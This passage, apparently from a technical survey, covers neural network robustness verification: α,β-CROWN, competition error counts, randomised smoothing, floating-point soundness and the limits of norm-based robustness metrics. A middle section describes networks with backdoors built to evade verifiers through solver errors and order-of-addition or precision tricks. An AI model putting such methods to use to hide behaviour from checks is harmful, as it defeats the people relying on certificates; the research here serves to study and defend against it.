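| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 88.5% |
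| ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes on average | 100% |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer, yet α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 instance and failed on more than a third of the transformer ones. Some of the VGG-16 instances allow only one pixel to change, so most of the network's ReLUs probably can't switch between active and inactive.

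These percentages also don't apply to ordinary test images, because the people who propose benchmarks choose the instances. For the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks, they removed images that basic bound propagation could certify.

One benchmark includes unfiltered results from its proposer, Konstantin Kaulen, who ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six networks with certified training, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, the verifier certified 35.49% of the images and ran out of time on 1.34%, so the true robust accuracy is between 35.49% and 36.83%. On a wider network at ε = 2/255, it certified 60.28% and ran out of time on 14.33%, so the true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%. The 2,994 timeouts across the six networks used about 35 days of computing time.

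All of these results are for a single ε. Finding the pointwise robustness ρ of an image takes a binary search, and each step is another verification problem. Seven steps narrow the starting range to under 1% of its width, so measuring distances takes several times as much computation as measuring certified accuracy.

### Bound propagation inside branch and bound

α,β-CROWN follows the same branch-and-bound procedure as the exact methods, but in each part of the problem it usually replaces the linear program with bound propagation. A graphics processor can propagate bounds for many parts at once.

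The α in the name refers to the slopes of the lines that replace uncertain ReLUs. The verifier tunes them by gradient ascent, raising the lower bound on the margin step by step. The small network at ε = 2.4 shows why it has to tune them again after each split. Before splitting, the best slope for h3 is 1/6 and the bound is −0.13. In the part where h2 is on, the bound is

−0.2 + 0.4α.

In the part where h2 is on, the old slope still gives a bound of −0.13, but α = 1 gives 0.2. In the part where h2 is off, α = 0 gives 0.6. Each part now has a positive bound, so the input is certified without solving a linear program.

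The β deals with the condition that a split adds. When h2 is on, x must be at most −1, but ordinary bound propagation still considers the whole range from −2.4 to 2.4. Suppose another layer followed and the verifier needed an upper limit on the margin in this part. Replacing h3 with the upper edge of its triangle gives

m ≤ 7.2 + (35/12)x,

which is 14.2 at x = 2.4. Since −1 − x can't be negative in this part, adding β(−1 − x) to the right-hand side keeps the inequality valid for any β of zero or more. With β = 35/12 the x terms cancel, leaving a limit of 4.28. The true maximum is 4. This is the same trick as multiplying and adding the baker's constraints, and the verifier tunes β along with α.

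A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple shows how much splitting contributes. It runs PGD and then bound propagation with tuned slopes, without splitting. It solved 46% of all instances but proved only 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that α,β-CROWN proved.

Several of the tools still use linear programming. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN runs a MILP solver after bound propagation has supplied tight limits for each unit. Vibecheck also includes MILP solving, and NeuralSAT and nnenum solve linear programs. PyRAT relies mainly on zonotopes, convex sets described by a centre and a list of shared error terms. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) consider MILP alone impractical for large networks and images.

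### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder to verify than ReLU networks of the same size. In their attention layers, each position in the input takes a weighted average of values from other positions. The network computes the weights by multiplying pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, then passing the results through a softmax. Neither step is piecewise linear, so the triangle relaxation and the 0–1 encoding don't apply to them.

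The α,β-CROWN team made the competition's vision transformers small for this reason. The models have two or three layers and three attention heads, classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and use a simpler normalisation step than standard transformers. The perturbation is at most 1/255 per pixel. A standard base-size vision transformer has 86 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many as these models.

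Part of the difficulty is bounding the softmax. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) solve one version of this problem exactly in *Vertex-Softmax*. Suppose an output is a weighted average of the values 0, 1 and 5, and the three scores that determine the weights can each range from 0 to 1. Bounding each weight separately gives a lower bound of 0.93 for the average. The true minimum is 1.20, which occurs when the scores for 0 and 1 are as high as possible and the score for 5 is as low as possible.

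Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi proved that the minimum always occurs with every score at one end of its range. With n scores there are 2^n such combinations, but once the values are sorted, the number to check grows only in proportion to n. The method improved certified rates on attention models for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. It can't remove the looseness caused by treating the scores as independent of one another.

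For text, verifiers usually perturb the vectors that represent words or sentences. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) points out that a certificate for a region around these vectors also covers any synonym replacement that stays inside the region. Such a certificate does not show whether distance between vectors is a natural measure for text.

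The competition's sentence benchmark takes this approach, but the proof covers only a small classifier, not the language model that produces its input. The language model first turns each sentence into a vector, which the benchmark reduces to 30 numbers. The verifier then checks the classifier, which has a single layer of 128 ReLUs, on a box that contains the vectors of several paraphrases.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to certifying a language model, with results on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Its certificates apply to individual attention queries, the vectors that help determine which other positions a head draws on. They cover the first two of GPT-2's 12 layers, with 480 queries from five text samples at each perturbation size. A certificate for these early layers doesn't establish that the model's next word stays the same.

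CROWN beat interval arithmetic on small models but did worse on GPT-2, which the paper attributes to a penalty that grows quadratically with layer width. Methods tuned on toy transformers may therefore not be the right ones for large models.

GPT-2 was released in 2019, and open-weight language models with hundreds of billions of parameters are thousands of times larger than GPT-2. None of these results certifies the output of a language model that people use today.

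### Randomised smoothing

Another kind of certificate does scale to large networks, because it only requires running them. It comes from randomised smoothing, the defence that takes a vote over noisy copies of an image. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in each pixel. If the network gives the top label with probability p, and p is above one half, the smoothed classifier keeps that label for every change with an L2 norm below

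r = σ · q(p),

where q(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p.

The formula comes from the case where the network gives the top label everywhere on the image's side of a flat boundary at distance r. With noise added, the image stays on that side with probability p if r = σ · q(p). This probability falls as the image moves straight toward the boundary, where it is one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the probability falls no faster for any other arrangement of labels, so the radius holds for any network. They used the radius to certify 49% accuracy on ImageNet photographs at an L2 distance of 0.5.

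The certificate differs in three ways from those of a verifier like α,β-CROWN.

The guarantee from randomized smoothing applies to the smoothed classifier and gives no information about the ρ of the original network. Someone who deploys the network without the noise is not covered by it.

The guarantee from randomized smoothing normally covers changes measured in the L2 norm. With a noise standard deviation of σ = 0.5 and a top-class probability of p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers, and changing each by 0.003, less than one of the 255 brightness steps, reaches that radius. The guarantee is therefore much more useful against changes to a few pixels than against small changes to all of them.

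The certificate can also be wrong, because p has to be estimated from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, then with 99.9% confidence p is at least 0.993, and the certified radius is 2.46σ. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to 3.81σ. At this confidence level, a test on 10,000 images could produce about ten false certificates.

Some of the competition's tools offer a similar compromise. For larger networks, NNV has a method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that also gives only probabilistic guarantees.

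### Errors in the solver's arithmetic

A complete verifier's guarantee of no error holds for real-number arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 2^24 gives 2^24 again, because the format has no room for the extra digit. Commercial LP and MILP solvers also accept small violations of their constraints, so a "proof" can depend on a solution slightly outside the permitted set.

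Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that this can produce false certificates for an ordinary trained network. They searched for images that a complete verifier had declared robust but for which the running network still had an adversarial example within ε. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), this attack works only if the verifier and the running network use different numerical precision. These errors arise when the smallest margin is almost exactly zero, so they should have little effect on the measured distance for a network that wasn't built to exploit them.

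A network built to deceive a verifier is more of a problem. Zombori and colleagues built one in 2021 that contained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on, and designed its weights to cause numerical errors in a verifier's MILP solver. Szász and colleagues later listed the results of this attack on eight verifier set-ups. The attack worked against MIPVerify and two others, all of which use some form of optimisation. It failed against the other five, which included versions of β-CROWN, the bound-propagation method at the core of α,β-CROWN.

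### Backdoors that depend on the computer

A verifier can solve the problem that Zombori's group exploited by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that its limits contain the true real-number result. Szász and colleagues argue that the real-number result is the wrong target, because the network people run is itself a floating-point program whose output depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers.

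One demonstration uses a single unit that adds 512 ones, then ω, then −ω, where ω = 2^53. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding in that order gives 512. If ω comes first, each 1 added after it is lost to rounding, and the total is 0. The unit's output therefore shows the order of addition, and the network can use it to switch on a backdoor when the total is 0. A simpler unit shows the precision by computing ω + 1 − ω with ω = 2^24, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit.

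Szász and colleagues added such units to an MNIST network from Wong and Kolter that other researchers had also used to test MIPVerify. Turning on the backdoor reduced the network's accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. One of the modified networks, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, had an accuracy of 0.11% when it classified images one at a time and 98.11% when it classified them in batches of ten.

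They then ran ten verifier set-ups on the first 100 test images. A verifier that accounted for every possible computation would certify none of these images.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | A different precision from the verifier's | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | Order of addition, easy for verifiers to cover | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | Order of addition, harder | 6 of 10 |
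| Order3 | Order of addition, hardest (the 512 ones) | 10 of 10 |

Order3 did not switch on in any of the eight environments the group tried, so its danger is theoretical for now. The Precision backdoors did switch on, and none of the set-ups detected them.

The attacker in these experiments designs the network, so the attack is a greater concern for people who download a network and rely on someone else's certificate than for researchers measuring networks they trained themselves. Still, Szász and colleagues cite work by Shanmugavelu and colleagues in which changing the order of operations was enough to create adversarial inputs.

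If the deployed system is deterministic, a verifier that follows exactly the same order of operations, precision and rounding gives limits that contain the network's real output. The certificate then holds only for that software and hardware. Covering every possible order of operations is much harder, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit. The researchers didn't build a verifier that solves the problem.

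### When verifiers disagree

Ordinary bugs also cause wrong answers. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the organisers recorded 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT and one for α,β-CROWN. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, which its developer blamed on a bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Vibecheck had none, although an AI system wrote its code. These counts combine false proofs with counterexamples that were missing or failed the organisers' check, so they don't give a rate of false proofs.

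The organisers usually don't know the right answer. When two tools disagree, they accept the counterexample if it is valid and otherwise accept the proof. A tool therefore loses points for a false certificate only if a competitor finds a counterexample.

The transformer benchmark shows the weakness of this rule. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs of robustness for all 200 images, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed every image on which PGD, with 1,000 restarts, found an adversarial example, so a counterexample is unlikely to expose a false proof. They warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT may be better at verifying these networks, but without an independent check, its 77 extra proofs are weak evidence that those images are robust.

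Numerical tolerance used to make some disagreements between tools impossible to settle. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, so one tool could prove a property while another submitted a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers ran each counterexample in a fixed software environment and required its input to satisfy the constraints exactly. If the output missed its condition by up to 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample couldn't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases might give different results in another environment.

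Two benchmarks contain problems whose answers are known in advance. SAT ReLU turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas into networks, using the kind of construction that Katz's group used to prove NP-completeness. Half of the formulas have a solution. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, got all 100 right, while SuperSimple gave 14 incorrect results. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples designed to be hard for PGD to find. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect results on its 60 instances, and α,β-CROWN made its only main-track error on this benchmark, which its own team had proposed. Tests like these can expose a faulty verifier, but a perfect score doesn't prove that the verifier's certificates on other problems are correct.

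A stronger reply is to make the verifier output a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. For the small network at ε = 2.4, the whole proof has two lines:

- If h2 is off, then m = 3 − x + h3. Since x ≤ 2.4 and h3 ≥ 0, m ≥ 0.6.
- If h2 is on, then m = 7 + 3x + h3. Since h3 ≥ −x − 2 and x ≥ −2.4, m ≥ 5 + 2x ≥ 0.2.

Checking the proof requires only multiplication and addition, which a program can do with exact fractions. If the check passes, the proof is valid even if the verifier that found it has bugs. A real proof needs an argument like this for every part that branch and bound created, so it can become very long. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. A checked proof would rule out solver errors like those that Zombori's group exploited, but a proof that used real-number arithmetic would still miss the Order3 backdoor.

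## What do these metrics leave out?

Even if a verifier found the exact pointwise robustness ρ of every test image, and a separate program checked every proof, the resulting robustness curve would leave out some kinds of failure. Each ρ is the distance, in one norm, from an image in a fixed test set to the nearest point where the network changes its own label. A network with high values of ρ could still misclassify a slightly rotated image, or keep its label after an image has changed enough to show something else.

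### Small distances and similar pictures

Goodfellow and his co-authors justified the L-infinity norm by the limited precision of image files. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this a "reasonable but arbitrary choice", because what people notice also depends on how many pixels change.

The table uses a made-up MNIST-sized image of a white vertical stroke, 2 pixels wide and 20 tall, on a black background. It compares two harmless changes to this image with the difference between a real 7 and a real 9. Brightness ranges from 0 to 1.

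| Change | L-infinity size | L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| Move the stroke one pixel to the right | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| Brighten the background by 60 steps out of 255 | 0.24 | 6.4 |
| Replace a certain MNIST 7 with a certain 9 | 0.996 | 3.21 |

The shift turns 20 pixels from white to black and 20 from black to white. This is the largest possible change in the L-infinity norm, yet the image still shows the same stroke. In the L2 norm, both harmless changes are about twice as large as the difference between the two digits.

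The 7 and the 9 come from *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), where Goodfellow looked for the closest pairs of MNIST digits with different labels. He preferred L-infinity to the L2 norm because a digit can be closer in L2 to one from another class than to a noisy copy of itself. L-infinity also handles the brighter background better, but under it the one-pixel shift is as large a change as swapping the digits.

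Small changes can also alter what an image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, cite a pattern of size 16/255 that makes a photograph of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, another ImageNet category. Random noise of the same size has no such effect. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) concludes that closeness in such norms may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds that these norms treat all pixels the same, although pixels on edges matter more to people.

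### Robustness to one kind of change

When an image made of n numbers is changed, the L2 size of the change is between 1 and √n times its L-infinity size. An MNIST image with ρ = 0.1 in the L-infinity norm can therefore have a ρ anywhere from 0.1 to 2.8 in the L2 norm. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 numbers, the upper end of the range is 388 times the lower end.

Training a network to resist changes in one norm can leave it weak against changes in another. For example, when Croce, Rauber and Hein attacked MNIST networks in the L2 norm, the one trained on L-infinity changes did far worse than the one trained on L2 changes. Tramèr's group cites several studies in which making networks more robust in one norm made them less robust to other small changes.

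Natural changes such as blur are further still from what these norms measure. Preble and colleagues added equal noise to every unit in one layer, which raised accuracy under AutoPGD at ε = 0.166 from 0% to 24%. A weaker version of the same noise did not help against motion blur, where accuracy was 29%, compared with 30% without noise. Noise shaped to match the effect of motion blur on the layer raised accuracy to 64%. But noise shaped for one natural change gave little or no protection against most others, whereas noise shaped for one attack worked much better against other attacks. Nothing they tried protected the networks against elastic distortion, which stretches parts of the image.

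A larger ρ doesn't guarantee more resistance to random noise. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, trained networks to tell bedrooms from churches. The estimated L-infinity distance to the nearest adversarial example was 1.75 times as large for a network trained with ordinary data augmentation as for one whose training they stopped early. But under strong random noise, the first network's accuracy fell to 51.5%, close to chance, while the second's was 74.3%. Networks trained on noisy images did well on both tests, so the two kinds of robustness can occur together.

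### Which changes a linear program can describe

The norm isn't a fixed part of the method. Tjeng and colleagues note that a MILP can search any set of inputs that is a union of polyhedra (shapes with flat sides), including a single point or a line segment.

A uniform change in brightness adds the same number b to every pixel, so the permitted images lie on a line and the program needs one variable for the input instead of one per pixel. Suppose the label of a two-pixel image switches once 3r₁ − r₂ reaches 8, where r₁ and r₂ are again the changes to the pixels. The L-infinity distance is 2, reached by raising the first pixel by 2 and lowering the second by 2. A change in brightness adds b to both pixels, so the condition becomes 2b ≥ 8 and the distance is 4.

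A sideways shift by part of a pixel is also linear if each pixel blends its old value with its neighbour's. As the shift grows, the image moves along a straight line from the original to the copy shifted by one pixel, then along another line to the copy shifted by two.

| Change | Images it can produce | Exact encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel within ε | A box | Linear constraints |
| Uniform brightness | A line segment | One variable |
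| Sideways shift of up to three pixels | Three connected segments | A few 0–1 variables |
| Blur with adjustable weights | A polyhedron | One variable per weight |
| Rotation by up to 10 degrees | A curve | None |

(Cutting off values below 0 or above 255 bends the straight lines, but 0–1 variables can represent the bends.)

A verifier can still certify rotations by covering the curve with small boxes. The boxes also contain images that no rotation produces, so the check can reject a robust input, as a convex relaxation can. If the change has only one variable, the network becomes a function of one number, like the small network in the first section. A program can then follow it from one linear region to the next.

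The harder problem is deciding which changes to include. Someone has to list the changes, such as brightness, shifts and blur, choose a limit for each, and decide whether they can occur together. Even exact distances for every change on the list don't rule out a failure under one that was left out.

### Distances learned from people

Instead of writing a list, researchers can learn a distance from people's judgements of similarity. The best-known example is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). It runs both images through a fixed network such as AlexNet, normalises the outputs of the internal layers and measures the distance between them, using weights fitted to those judgements. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS in place of an L2 or L-infinity budget. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) develops certificates in this distance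 for classifiers that give each image the label of the nearest stored example.

But LPIPS is itself a neural network, and attacks work on it. *E-LPIPS* (2019) describes image pairs that look different to people but have a small LPIPS distance, and pairs that look nearly the same but have a large one. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that changes too small to see often reverse which of two images a metric scores as closer to a third. The images within a given LPIPS distance of an original may therefore include some that no longer show the same thing, so robustness measured this way depends on the faults of a second network.

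Tramèr's group proved that a perfect distance measure would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. They call a distance measure aligned if every image is closer to all images with the same true label than to any image with a different one. Given such a measure and one correctly labelled example of each class, anyone could classify a new image without error by finding the nearest example.

This theorem sets a higher standard than a robustness test needs. A test at budget ε only requires that no input within ε has a different true label, and a small enough L-infinity budget usually meets that condition. But a budget this small also excludes most of the harmless shifts and brightness changes that a good network should tolerate.

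### When the right answer changes

A budget that is too large causes a different problem, because ρ measures how far an input can move before the network's label changes, regardless of whether the label should have changed sooner. In the extreme case, a constant classifier has infinite ρ. On the small network at x = 0, the label changes at −2.5 and at 3. Suppose people would change their label at −3 and at 2. The network is then wrong between −3 and −2.5, where it has changed its label too early, and between 2 and 3, where it should have changed it already, for a total length of 1.5. If retraining moved the network's label changes to −4 and 4, ρ would rise from 2.5 to 4, but the total length of the wrong intervals would also rise, to 3.

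Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, named this fault excessive invariance. They called an input an invariance-based adversarial example if its true label has changed but the network's output has not. (It isn't an adversarial example in the sense used so far, which requires the network's label to change.)

To find such inputs, they built an image classifier that also runs backwards. It turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains, uses the first 1,000 as the scores for ImageNet's 1,000 categories and ignores the rest. They combined the scores from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting images looked like the second photograph, but the network gave them exactly the same scores as the first. The network's error rate on ordinary photographs was 29.5%,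 about the same as a standard network's. A gradient search produced the same kind of failure on the widely used ResNet-152.

These images can be any distance from the original. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that excessive invariance also appears within the usual perturbation limits, and that networks trained to be robust in a norm are more prone to it than undefended ones.

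### What people see within the budget

Tramèr's group tested this on MNIST with human judges. For each of 100 test digits, a program took digits from other classes, rotated and shifted them slightly, picked the one closest to the original and changed the original toward it within ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that kept the changes within ε. Forty people then labelled a mixture of changed and unchanged digits. The table shows how often at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new label.

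| L-infinity budget | Changes by program | Changes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

At a budget of 0.3, an undefended network assigned people's new label to 33% of the images that had changed meaning, while a network adversarially trained at that budget assigned it to none of them. The samples are small, since only 21 of the program's 100 images met the 70% threshold, but every robust network did worse than the undefended one.

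The group then examined a network from Zhang and colleagues, which had a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the program's 100 images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from its certificates, but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the images changed by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. A network that never changed its label would score about the same, because people saw a new digit in 37% of the first set and 88% of the second. The certificates are mathematically valid, but at ε = 0.4 many of the answers they certify are wrong.

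A perturbation budget of 0.4 is large for MNIST. At ε = 0.5, any image can be turned into a uniform grey with brightness 0.5. The network must give that grey image some label, so it can't be robust on correctly classified images of more than one digit. At 0.4, black can become 0.4 and white 0.6, which leaves only faint contrast. The exact adversarial error of 48.98% that Tjeng's group computed at this budget may therefore include some label changes that people would agree with. Bastani's budget of 20 steps, or 0.078, is much less likely to cause this problem.

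Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the fault, and Tramèr's group used a simple model to explain why. Suppose one feature is always 0.5 or −0.5 and determines the true label, while a second is 1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label. Collecting and cleaning a data set can create a strong link between the second feature and the label, just as the number of bright pixels in MNIST helps to identify an 8. A network that uses only the second feature, like the one-feature classifier that Göpfert's group plotted, then has high robust accuracy at every ε below 1. But changing the first feature by slightly more than 0.5 reverses the true label without changing the network's output.

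The model suggests that training on more varied images might help. When Tramèr's group also rotated and shifted the training digits, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained to resist large L-infinity changes still did worse than an undefended network.

### People and attacked photographs

CIFAR-10 researchers normally use a perturbation budget of 8/255, assuming that changes this small never alter what people see. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested this assumption on a network with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, the best result at the time. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network had misclassified.

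The three people averaged about 64% accuracy on these images, 25 percentage points lower than on the originals. The researchers classed an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or about 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

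Removing the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. If people labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, so 100% may be the wrong target at this budget. The researchers' forecast of what unlimited computing power could achieve was also about 90%.

These corrections are rough, because three team members are a small and unrepresentative panel. The 79.49% may also be too high. AutoAttack returned only one adversarial example per image, and when people couldn't recognise that one, there may have been another within 8/255 that they would still label correctly. Which images become invalid also depends on the network under attack. A fragile network can be fooled by a faint change, so few of its images would become invalid, and the error in the usual score probably grows as networks become more robust.

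*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes an informal test at the same budget. Attacks had changed the label that Fort's network gave one picture from "house" to "road" and another from "sea" to "mountain". Most of a lecture audience, choosing from a short list of labels, agreed with the network's new labels. The test shows that this can happen, but two pictures shown by a designer of the defence are weak evidence about how often it does.

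One remedy is to count an input as an adversarial example only if a person would still give it the original label, as the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) does. This removes the invalid images in principle, but no linear program can include the condition, because nobody has a formula for what a person would see. Networks can also keep a label after a very large change to the input, and *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes helps with this problem.

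### Attackers who don't keep changes small

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that most work on defences studied an abstract game unconnected to a specific security problem. They asked researchers to state an attacker's goals and abilities. For example, an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign. Someone uploading a banned picture can crop it, add a border or use a different picture, because the filter has no original to compare it with.

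An attacker who can choose any input may not need to alter it. If a network misclassifies 1% of ordinary images, an attacker who tries 100 unrelated images has a 63% chance of finding at least one mistake. This attack does not depend on the ρ of those images.

Researchers who study small changes reply that resisting them is a minimal test of robustness. An attacker who can make large changes to an image file can also make small ones, so a network's accuracy against that attacker can't exceed its robust accuracy at a small ε. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) concedes that these norms are not an adequate measure of similarity, but defends work on this "simple domain" in the hope that its results will carry over to realistic problems.

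The argument holds only if the realistic attacker can also make the small changes. Someone who puts a sticker on a street sign can't adjust every pixel of a camera's image by a chosen amount, so a network with a tiny ρ might still resist that attack. The test also has to use changes small enough to keep the true label the same, or a perfect classifier would fail it.

Training a network to pass a small-change test can make it worse at recognizing larger changes, even with a suitable budget. Tramèr's group found that adversarial training with budgets below 0.1 already made MNIST networks more likely to miss larger changes that turned one digit into another. The test is therefore more useful for exposing weak networks than as the main goal of training.

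### Inputs outside the test set

A deployed network mostly receives inputs that nobody has tested. Global robustness would cover them by requiring every possible input to have ρ above some ε, but this is too strict. Any network that uses two labels has a boundary between them, and inputs next to the boundary have ρ close to zero. On the small network, for example, x = 2.9 has ρ = 0.1.

One workable version limits how fast the scores can change. The slope of the small network's margin never exceeds 3, so the margins of two inputs 0.1 apart differ by at most 0.3. This holds even for untested inputs, and it gives the same kind of lower bound on ρ as CLEVER's inequality. For a large network, the margin may be steepest at inputs that look like static, which would make the bound too weak to be useful for real photographs.

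Buzhinsky and colleagues mention an earlier compromise that groups the data into clusters and returns spheres, where the network provably gives all inputs within a sphere the same label. Inputs outside the spheres have no guarantee. Buzhinsky's group, like Mangal's, concentrates on inputs that are likely to occur, but it uses a generative model instead of the standard probability distribution.

A generative model turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic image. Small changes to the code tend to alter features such as a face's expression rather than individual pixels. Buzhinsky's group trained such models on each class of image, then measured pointwise robustness, frequency and severity in the space of codes. To measure robustness on one photograph, they found its code and moved it slightly toward a typical image of the class. They then used PGD to look for the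 smallest further change that made the network misclassify the resulting image.

The table compares average distances for networks that classify faces as male or female (CelebA) and scenes as bedrooms or churches (LSUN). Pixel distance is the root-mean-square change per pixel, and latent distance is scaled so that a typical code has length 1.

| Images | Training | Accuracy | Pixel distance | Latent distance |
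|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Ordinary | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.091 |
| CelebA | With noisy images | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.084 |
| LSUN | Ordinary | 98.0% | 0.0031 | 0.095 |
| LSUN | With noisy images | 93.5% | 0.0167 | 0.084 |

Training on noisy images made the pixel distance 3.5 to 5.4 times as long and the latent distance slightly shorter. Across all the networks for these two collections, latent distance rose with accuracy on unchanged images but was not positively correlated with pixel distance. On MNIST, the two distances rose together. All these distances come from PGD, so they are upper bounds. The networks had only about 300,000 parameters.

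The latent measure also has weaknesses. In one setting, about half of the smallest changes found on CelebA produced visible flaws, so the search was partly exploiting faults in the generative model. On MNIST, the changes were so large that they left the part of the latent space on which the generative model had trained. The model can also generate unlimited test images, so the measure would no longer depend on the test set, but generated faces and scenes had shorter latent distances than real ones. Buzhinsky's group attributed this to the generated images' lower quality.

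Exact methods could replace PGD here. If the generative model is also a ReLU network, joining it to the classifier gives a single ReLU network whose input is the latent code, and a MILP can encode that network. The combined network would have to be small enough for a verifier to handle. The distance would be exact for that generative model, but a different model could give a different distance for the same classifier.

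### Text and language models

Researchers have no counterpart to the brightness step for text. Counting changed words is simple, but "the film was bad" and "the film was not bad" differ by one word and have opposite meanings, while "I enjoyed the film" and "watching it was a pleasure" share no words and mean nearly the same. Tramèr's group cites a study in which Kaushik and colleagues asked people to reverse the meaning of documents with as few edits as possible. As with the hand-altered digits, a classifier that kept its original label after such edits would be wrong.

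Verifiers usually rely on distances between word vectors, which, as with LPIPS, raises the question of whether nearby vectors have similar meanings. A list of permitted substitutions avoids that question. If each of ten words in a sentence has five acceptable synonyms, the sentence has 6^10, or about 60 million, versions. A program can encode the choice exactly by giving each candidate word a 0–1 variable and requiring one word per position. But the answer then depends on who wrote the list, and a synonym that fits one sentence may be wrong in another.

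ρ is harder to apply to language models because its definition requires a clear change of label, and a language model's answers can differ in wording without differing in substance. A person or another model has to decide which answers count as failures before anyone can measure the distance to the nearest one. Many attacks also have no original input to stay close to. Someone who wants a model to give forbidden instructions can write any prompt, so even an exact distance around a list of known prompts would cover very little of what that person might try.
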